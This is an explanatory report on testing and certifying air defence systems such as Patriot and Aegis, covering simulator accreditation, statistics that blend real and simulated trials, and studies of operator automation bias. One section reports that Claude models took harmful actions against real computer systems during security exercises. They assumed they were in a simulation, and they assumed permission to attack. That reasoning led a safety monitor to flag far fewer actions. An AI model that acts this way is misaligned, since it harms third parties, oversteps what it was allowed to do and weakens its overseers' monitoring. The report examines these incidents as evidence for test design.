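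A second model of the same destroyers predicts how well they would survive damage. The Navy used it for a final vulnerability report in fiscal year 2025 without updating it to match the ships as built, and without verifying, validating or accrediting it. DOT&E concluded that nobody can confirm that the report's findings are accurate. The Navy blamed shortages of money and time. One of the destroyers, the USS Michael Monsoor, deployed in March 2025 before finishing its operational testing.

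The live tests needed to accredit the raid models for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford have been late. DOT&E expected the ship to resume operational testing in the 2025 fiscal year, and described the self-defence tests as critical to accreditation. The Ford had by then completed a 262-day deployment. A year later, DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* still listed the self-defence tests as to be done.

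More live firings would not fill every gap, because the targets are too simple. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Navy's supersonic target drone cannot yet imitate the evasive turns or steep dives of some anti-ship missiles. The Navy's unmanned ship for close-in tests is near the end of its service life. Models of enemy equipment are also scarce, and recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment had only two that the intelligence agencies had validated. Testers may therefore have no live trial to compare with a simulated defence against a diving missile, and the simulated missile may itself be partly guesswork.

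### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment, built for the F-35 fighter's operational tests, is a network of simulators in which pilots fly against simulated aircraft and air defences. Trey Rawls, who commanded the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC, called it the only place for very realistic high-end training and complex testing in a secure setting.

If pilots can fly such a battle only in the simulator, testers have no real battle to compare it with. They can still compare parts of the simulator with reality, such as a simulated radar's detection range with a measured one, or check it against simpler battles staged on a test range. To extend those results to a full battle, they need an engineering argument that the parts will also interact correctly. Much of what went wrong in 1988 and 2003 involved how the parts interacted.

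The F-35 trials in the simulator finished by late September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March. The aircraft's software has changed since then, so the simulator needs a new model of the aircraft. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, engineers began installing the new model in August 2024 and planned to deliver it in late 2025, after limited checks but before the validation needed for accreditation. They planned formal accreditation for early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and planned to have both the original site in Maryland and a new one in Nevada accredited by September 2027.

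The real software has changed repeatedly. The programme planned three iterations of the latest version and needed at least 13. In the 2025 fiscal year, testers wrote 17 reports of faults in it, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions. A model of an earlier version would not contain those new faults. DOT&E wants a new simulator model for each release of new capabilities, but the programme planned to fund only two more after the current one. An accreditation should therefore specify the version of the weapon's software as well as the purpose, and lapse when the software changes in a way that matters.

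Poor records from the real aircraft can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system does not log these resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them. A simulator that never needed a reset would therefore match the records more closely than it matched the aircraft.

American missile defence has similar problems. DOT&E lists the need for an adequate, accredited set of models with well-understood limits among the national system's five main challenges, as it did the year before. Funding for a detailed simulation of the whole system ended in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E reports that the Navy is still developing a new simulation in stages for the next major version of Aegis. It also reports that the Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft for testing how air defences track and identify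 aircraft, and must borrow them from the other services. These test flights are the ones a certifier would most need for checking whether a simulator misidentifies friendly jets as often as the real system does.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator with a known error can still make a small set of real trials more informative. The testers run it across all the conditions in the claim, then correct its average by the error they found in the paired trials, the ones they carried out both in reality and in simulation:

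estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

In the earlier example, the system hit 75 per cent of 20 real targets and the simulator predicted 85 per cent, an overestimate of 10 percentage points. Suppose the simulated system hits 80 per cent of targets over 10,000 runs covering all the conditions. Subtracting the 10 points gives an estimate of 70 per cent. This is lower than the real 75 per cent because the 20 test targets were slightly easier than average in the simulator.

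If Y is the real result of a trial, S the simulated result, n the number of paired trials and N the number of additional simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − S) / n + Var(S) / N

With very many simulated runs, the second part of the variance almost disappears. The first part is smaller than the variance from real trials alone only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. In the example, the standard error falls from 9.7 percentage points to 6.7, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 42 real firings. But the figure of 42 is based on only two disagreements between the simulator and the real firings, and it would have been 29 if the simulator had wrongly predicted one more hit.

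Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. A closely related method, control variates, gives the simulator a weight w according to how well it predicts the real results:

estimate = real average + w × (average of all simulated runs − simulated average in the paired trials)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, showed that the best weight gives a variance of

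(Var(Y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. With very many simulated runs, n real trials become as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) real trials alone. The table shows this number for 20 real trials, assuming the real and simulated results vary by the same amount.

| Correlation | Simple correction | Best weighting |
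|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 real trials | 205 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 22 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 |

With a poor simulator, the simple correction makes the estimate worse by adding the simulator's own noise. The best weighting avoids this, but only if the testers know the correlation between simulated and real results. If they observe a correlation of 0.8 in 20 pairs, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, so their 20 real trials could be worth as few as 29 trials or as many as 127.

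*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes software that drops the simulated correction whenever the confidence interval for the correlation includes zero. Testers could take the same precaution, provided they write the rule down before they see the results.

### Results from cars and robots

The benefit of adding simulated tests varies across published experiments. Luo and colleagues compared 138 real drives through road junctions with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, then added 781 simulated drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and an equally precise estimate from real drives alone would have required 807 of them. The simulator rebuilt scenes that a car had already recorded, an advantage that an air defence simulator may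 lack.

The same paper includes a test of a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. Across 200 paired trials, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and adding the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a per cent. The team then used some of the pairs to train a program to predict the real result from the simulated one. Training on 50 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer count in the estimate, so the net reduction in variance was only about 6 per cent. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, about 6 per cent more real tests would have achieved the same reduction, not the 38 per cent more given in the paper.

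In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 per cent. Under the formula for the best weighting, the reduction would be about half. The difference arises partly because they used wider confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. They warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few real trials, and in their experiments adding simulated runs sometimes made this worse.

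Another of their results matters more for certification. When one robot program picked up objects from four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about a fifth. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number at all. The simulator had captured little except that one position was harder than the others. An air defence simulator might correlate well with test firings because it shows that distant targets are harder to hit, yet be useless for predicting which friendly jets the system will mistake for missiles. A certifier should therefore ask for the correlation within each important condition.

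Pairing trials is also difficult because nobody can repeat a live intercept in exactly the same wind with the same target. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for pairing by training a program on simulations and other related data to predict real results, then correcting its average prediction using real trials not used in training. In a test of a driving program in Germany, adding results from the United States reduced the variance by 15 to 20 per cent. In another experiment, using results from five earlier versions of a program to help evaluate the latest one reduced the variance by 38.4 per cent, although the "real" results came from a more detailed simulator.

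This could reduce the problem that each software change restarts the count of trials. Trials of an earlier version still could not count toward the new one, but they could improve the predictions and so lower the number of new trials needed. Luo and colleagues say that the data in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

### Failures nobody has seen and conditions nobody has tried

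All these methods estimate averages. They work reasonably well for the share of missiles that a system hits, because a modest number of trials produces both hits and misses. False alarms on friendly aircraft are much rarer.

Suppose testers fly 20 friendly aircraft past a system, and neither the real computer nor the simulated one mistakes any of them for a missile. The testers then simulate 100 million passes and get 200 false alarms. The combined estimate is two per million plus a correction of zero, which is below the tolerable rate of 2.4 per million. Because all 20 differences between the real and simulated results were zero, the formula gives a margin of error of only about 0.3 per million.

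That precision is false, because twenty clean passes are compatible with a real false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent, nearly 60,000 times the tolerable rate. The simulated passes cannot lower that limit, because nobody has observed whether the simulator fails when the real system does. If false alarms are rare and equally common in both, the correlation between simulated and real false alarms is roughly the share of real ones that the simulator reproduces, so testers would need real false alarms to measure it. The rule of three requires 1.2 million trials, and even a guaranteed correlation of 0.8 would only reduce that to about 430,000.

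The correction measured in the paired trials applies to conditions without real trials only if the simulator's error is the same there. A simulator that doesn't model interference between radars might match reality perfectly for a single Patriot radar, so the measured correction would be zero. Applying that correction to a group of radars would hide the ghost tracks that interference causes. Badithela and colleagues therefore choose their real trials at random from all the conditions they want to draw conclusions about. Military test planners can seldom do this, because they have to work with the targets, ranges and weather available.

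Testers who choose difficult cases can weight the results by how often they expect each case to occur in war, but weighting can't make up for a case with no trials. If a claim covers groups of up to ten radars and the testers have only used one, they can run real trials with several or limit the claim to one radar.

For rare failures, simulation is most useful for deciding which real trials to run. If a simulated computer mistakes a jet for a missile at one angle of descent, testers can fly a real jet at that angle with its transponder off and see whether the real computer makes the same mistake. A confirmed error is strong evidence against the safety claim. If the real computer identifies the jet correctly, the testers have found a fault in the simulator. Badithela and colleagues suggest improving on this by concentrating real trials where the simulator and reality disagree most.

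### Systems that respond to signs of a test

The comparison so far has assumed that the system behaves the same way in a test and in use. In 1988, GAO criticised tests of Aegis and other weapons because the crews knew the test range. Learned software can also respond to signs that it is being tested.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models, which are general-purpose AI and not weapons, broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

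The model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same computer outputs without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as signs of a real system. Another model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and mistook it for a complete replica. It stopped its attack once it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

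Anthropic found no single cause. It suggested that, because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are uncertain. Its pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe.

It then recreated the situation in a simulator, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, and only when they had stated that their surroundings were fake. They were correct, so the experiment cannot show how often they would cause harm in a real setting, or whether they would recognise that it was real.

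Learned software in an air defence system can also behave differently depending on features that distinguish a test from real use, even without anything like a belief about being tested. A certifier can't infer anything about an air defence system from these percentages, though, and a computer that follows written rules, like Patriot's, doesn't reason about whether a war is real.

Suppose developers train an agent on simulated missile attacks and recordings of real peacetime air traffic. The agent could learn to fire at tracks with artificial noise and hold fire on tracks with real radar noise. It would score perfectly in the simulator and in live peacetime trials, but hold fire on real missiles. If the missiles came from test-range recordings and the friendly aircraft from a simulator, the agent could learn the reverse and fire at real friendly aircraft.

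Testers can look for this by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns from the original record, the model acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. With added evidence that the company was real, the rate was almost the same, at 67 per cent. With an added notice that access was not permitted, it fell to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. The comparison showed that the model was responding to signs about permission rather than signs that the company was real.

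For an air defence system, testers could put real radar noise on a simulated missile's track, or replace the noise on a real aircraft's track with simulated noise. They should also vary the reported state of the launchers. If the launchers are empty in every live trial and the software receives that information, it could learn to behave differently when they are loaded. If testers compared 3,000 independent pairs of original and altered inputs and the decision never changed, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that the altered feature changes fewer than one decision in 1,000. That result would apply only to the features the testers thought to alter and to tracks like those they used.

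Testers should also be wary of the system's own explanations. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to look for dangerous behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. If a weapon's software gives operators a written reason for each recommendation, testers should score the recommendation against the object's true identity before anyone reads the reason.

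## Testing the operators together with the machine

A machine's recommendation can mislead an operator, much as the model's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. The case for using Patriot depended on crews catching the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they did. A certifier needs to know how often the crew and the machine fail together, which separate tests won't show.

### Too much trust and too little

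Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, in which operators notice fewer of the machine's faults than they would when doing the job by hand. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice from a system that outperforms the person. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the system as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. In 2003, such an operator might have accepted Patriot's label for an object falling steeply from a great height, but doubted its label for an object descending towards a friendly air base.

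Too much trust leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine missed it, such as an incoming missile that triggered no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if the operator could reasonably have found evidence against the machine. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the missiles left before the crew could check the object's speed, so teaching the crew to be more sceptical would not have given it more time. Before testing a crew, a certifier should therefore list the machine's likely errors, the information that would reveal each one, and how many seconds an operator needs to find it.

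### A cockpit aid that was sometimes wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on these errors in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map never were.

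Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do.

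Pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Experience may not protect against omissions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of highly computerised airliners. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss what the computer had missed.

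The aid raised the students' total score from about 84 correct responses to 89. They gained 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost six on the 12 where it failed. A certifier who saw only the totals would approve the aid. That might be reasonable if all errors were equally serious, but not if the 11 gains involve routine tasks and some of the six losses involve friendly aircraft.

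### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to air defence. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst and chose at random whether the advice was right.

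Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a short introductory course could make operators trust a system too much. But the survey compared different people at one time and involved no training, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

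The participants also did little better than chance at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would average 2.5. They therefore had little to lose by taking advice, so these figures may not apply to operators who can identify aircraft well.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When an AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier aircraft, a cadet had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for a member of the public. The study's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they are shares of a larger set of trials that includes correct advice.

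The 95 per cent intervals for the two groups don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but training may not explain it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. The estimates adjust for this, but not for every other way people who choose a military academy differ from their peers. The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

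The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would indicate a lot of algorithm aversion. In both groups, though, the number of trials is about what the design would produce if the study counted all AI advice on the easier aircraft, even advice that matched the person's first answer. If so, many of those "rejections" were cases where people kept an answer that was already right.

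The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had had "extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under both, so the cadets had matched their trust to a label, although Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of calibrated trust. Crews may likewise rely on a system more once an authority has certified it as safe, so testers should describe it to them in the words they will hear in service.

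### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in succession for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with the participant at random half the time.

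When the robot disagreed, the 135 people tested in a laboratory reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 tested online 67 per cent. The laboratory group had been right in 72 per cent of all rounds before hearing the robot, but after a disagreement only 54 per cent of its answers were right. The online group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People who reversed their answer had been less sure of it to begin with. People were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which is the safer direction for the people on the ground.

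The symbol was gone and nobody told the participants whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had no way of learning that the robot's advice was worthless. Much of their reliance on it may not be automation bias by the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use. But it shows how readily people accept an untested machine's opinion when their own evidence is weak, as a crew's is when the track is ambiguous.

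The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included one. After three months of working with a robot or a human adviser, 62 American military cadets faced a dilemma about trading soldiers' lives against civilians'. Written advice changed the choice of 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human. The groups were small and the task was not target identification, but some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. On the Vincennes, the officer advising the captain trusted his shipmates over his own readout. Exercises should therefore include false reports from people as well as from the machine.

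### No published catch rate for trained crews

None of these experiments tested trained air defence crews under time pressure. The pilots were trained but were flying an airliner, and the cadets were students working alone, with a time limit, on drawings of aircraft.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a test in which 28 pathology experts used an AI to help estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without time pressure. In 38 of 560 estimates, an expert gave up a better judgement for the AI's worse one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The finding about error size is hard to apply to air defence, because a crew either fires on a friendly aircraft or doesn't.

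| People tested | Time pressure | How often they followed wrong or random advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a cockpit aid | Several tasks at once | 65% |
| Pilots in a simulator | None stated | Nearly all, for one false alarm |
| Pathology experts | With and without | 7% of all estimates |
| Young members of the public | 7 or 10 seconds | 18% |
| West Point cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | 8% |
| Participants advised by a robot | None | 58% and 67% |

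The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the groups. But they vary so widely that a certifier can't apply a typical human catch rate from the literature to a Patriot crew. Hawley's report on Patriot crews in the later operational test gives no counts from which to estimate their catch rate.

### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study, that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer similar modes, from manual identification to firing unless somebody intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Patriot crews trained by repeating drills. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically,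 and their training material warned that the equipment could fail.

According to the Georgetown study, the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on the human, and each had accidents consistent with that approach. Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification by their system, while the Vincennes's crew ignored correct data from theirs. The study overstates its case in saying that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, because the system left identification to the crew, but the broader contrast still holds.

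It fits the Gettysburg shootdown less well. That happened a month after the study appeared, on a ship whose crew should have learned the Navy's scepticism and whose IFF had been failing for weeks. It was still close to an error of omission, because the system failed to mark the returning jets as friendly and the crew did not correct for this. In this case, the Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent too much trust in a machine.

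A 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of the Navy's caution, suggests a possible reason. It warned sailors that IFF might be malfunctioning and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who followed this would doubt the equipment in principle but act as if it worked when they were in a hurry. There is no evidence that the Gettysburg's crew had learned from a manual more than 30 years old. But a certifier should ask what the current rule is for when time is short, because that rule can matter more than the crew's general attitude to the machine.

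The comparison can't show which service is safer. Each has had only a few shootdowns, the missions differ, and nobody has counted the friendly aircraft that each system handled correctly.

### Calculating the joint failure rate

Suppose a machine mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 as a missile. If operators catch 90 per cent of these errors, one friendly track in 10,000 is wrongly engaged. If they catch 30 per cent, seven in 10,000 are.

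The crew can also make mistakes of its own, so the full calculation is

joint failure rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)h

Here m is the machine's error rate on friendly tracks, c is the share of those errors that the crew catches, and h is how often the crew fires on a friendly track that the machine labelled correctly. The Vincennes shootdown falls largely under h. If h is one in 10,000, it doubles the joint rate in the 90 per cent example, and a test that included only machine errors would miss half the risk.

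Testers also have to count how often the crew rejects a correct recommendation. If the crew rejects 5 per cent of them, five of every 100 missiles that the machine correctly identified will go unchallenged. Testers have to count silent failures separately, using simulated missiles that the machine doesn't report.

A more accurate machine lowers the catch rate the crew must achieve and shortens the test needed to show it. Suppose the authority applies the earlier limit of 2.4 per million to wrongful engagements, and the crew adds no errors of its own. If the machine mislabels one friendly track in 1,000, the crew must catch 99.76 per cent of the errors. By the rule of three, showing this requires the crew to catch all of about 1,250 planted errors. If the machine mislabels one in 10,000, the crew needs to catch only 97.6 per cent, and 125 planted errors would be enough.

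### Planting wrong recommendations

Real machine errors are too rare to wait for, so testers have to plant them in a simulator or in a battery with no missiles loaded. If a crew catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. If the machine mislabels exactly one friendly track in 1,000, the rate at which it mislabels a friendly track and the crew misses the error is then between 0.3 and 2.2 in 10,000, leaving aside the crew's own errors.

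The machine's error rate is also uncertain. If testers saw ten errors in 10,000 tracks, the true rate could be as high as 1.8 in 1,000. Combining that figure with the lowest plausible catch rate gives a joint rate of about four in 10,000, four times the simple estimate. A certifier should use the higher figure. Each interval leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the true rate lies beyond its unfavourable end, so the combined limit holds with at least 95 per cent confidence.

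Fifty planted errors count as fewer than 50 independent trials if a few crews face all of them. Suppose five crews face ten each, and the results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2. The correction for grouped trials reduces the 50 to about 18 independent trials and widens the interval to roughly 65 to 99 per cent. Testing 25 crews with two errors each is better. The crews should be ordinary ones, since hand-picked crews would show only what the best operators can do.

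The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones. The machine is most likely to mislabel aircraft that look like missiles, and those aircraft will fool people more often too. If crews catch 90 per cent of obvious errors but only 30 per cent of subtle ones, and 80 per cent of the machine's real errors are subtle, crews will catch 42 per cent of its errors in service. Testers who planted only obvious errors would have reported a catch rate of 90 per cent.

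Operators are more alert when errors are frequent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that catches most errors when one recommendation in five is wrong may therefore catch far fewer when one in 1,000 is. Testing at the real error rate takes a long time. Even at a rate of one in 200, planting 50 wrong recommendations takes 10,000 recommendations, or 100 days of exercises at 100 a day. Testers can instead try several higher rates, such as one in five, one in 20 and one in 100. If the catch rate drops as errors become rarer, they should expect it to be lower still in service.

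Testers should also vary how long operators have to decide and report the catch rate for each length of time, since a rate measured when operators have a minute shows little about what happens when they have 10 seconds. They also need to test each control mode separately, because the same hesitation over a planted error counts as a catch in semi-automatic mode but a failure in automatic mode.

Crews who know they are being tested may look for tricks, or may shoot freely because nothing real is at stake. Testers can reduce this effect by planting false recommendations in ordinary training over several months, telling crews that this will happen but not when. Comparing the results with those from an announced test would give some idea of how large the effect is, though no exercise will reproduce the fear of being hit. Afterwards, testers should tell the crews which recommendations were false.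 They then need to check whether a programme meant to reduce automation bias has instead caused algorithm aversion, where crews reject correct recommendations.

### What a human check is worth

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls the common belief that a human decision-maker is the main protection against a faulty weapon a "false sense of security". Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Kahn is more hopeful about armed forces than about commercial users, because armed forces can control how their people train and how they test and use a system.

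Some experimental evidence supports that hope. In a second study, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, with a similar cockpit aid. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.8 of the aid's six wrong instructions, while those whose training explained errors of omission and commission followed 2.6. Merely telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did displaying the word "verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

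The second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, and the pairs were students who had just learned the task, so experienced operators might do better. Still, a certifier should not assume that adding a person halves the errors.

If a Patriot crew responded as those students did, explaining the errors would raise the share it catches from 36 to 57 per cent. With a machine that mislabels one friendly track in 1,000, the joint error rate would fall from 6.4 to 4.3 in 10,000. That is a good result for inexpensive training, but halving the machine's error rate instead would lower the joint rate further, to 3.2 in 10,000.

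Another proposal, which Holbrook and colleagues base on an experiment about planning healthy meals, is to make operators think before they see the machine's answer. In their own experiment, however, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The procedure may work better when operators have evidence to recheck, such as a track's speed and height, but someone would have to test that with real crews.

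The critics are right about any human check that nobody has measured. A law or policy can require human judgement, but it doesn't determine how many errors the person will catch. Until a crew has been tested on planted errors under realistic conditions, the certifier should judge the system on the machine's error rate alone. If the crew then catches 45 of 50 planted errors without rejecting too many real missiles, the certifier can assume in the safety claim that it catches 78 per cent, which allows for the small sample.

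## Approval, limits on use and monitoring afterwards

Someone must decide whether a dozen live firings, an accredited simulator and a crew that catches 78 per cent of planted errors are enough to approve a system. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes three separate processes that inform this decision in the United States. Lawyers check whether the weapon has any lawful use, and testers find out what it can do. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials also check compliance with Directive 3000.09, once before development and again before fielding.

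### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption

The latest published text of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes systems that a person can override, so it covers an automatic mode like Patriot's.

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is needed again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials must then verify that trained operators can understand the system and switch its functions off, that tests covered realistic conditions and enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if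 it misbehaves. They must also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

Many ship and base defences do not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that strike "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) to defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode appear to qualify, although the Pentagon says little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Exempt systems still need a legal review, testing and a written record of why the exemption applies.

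The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the system. In 2003 the Army intended Patriot's automatic mode for use against missiles, but the danger was to aircraft that nobody intended to shoot. So a certifier of an exempt system should ask for the same evidence on wrongful engagements that the senior officials would have wanted.

A system that has passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include crew controls, so the standby arrangement that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire might not have required a new review. A separate rule might have led to more testing of it, because the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, can order extra tests for each new "operating state" of a system.

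The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. Human Rights Watch also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revised directive made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

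The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could arguably meet by deciding to switch on automatic mode for an afternoon. Some officials describe the policy as stricter than that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's claim that the directive keeps a human in the loop.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

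On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 review as their example on 23 September, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. Anyone certifying a system now should confirm in writing which version applies.

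Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into such an accident so that the host country would restrict American bases. If he is right, a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic would understate the danger.

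The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, dates from December 2024, and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development dates from February 2025. Both are guides to planning tests and judging results. A certifier should check for later amendments.

DOT&E has shrunk since it issued the manual. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, saying this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. Directive 3000.09 still relies on the office to set standards for testing and for collecting data after fielding, and to say which changes need retesting.

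NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's auditors, in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. A certifier should ask for the test records, because a programme's statement that it complied may be wrong.

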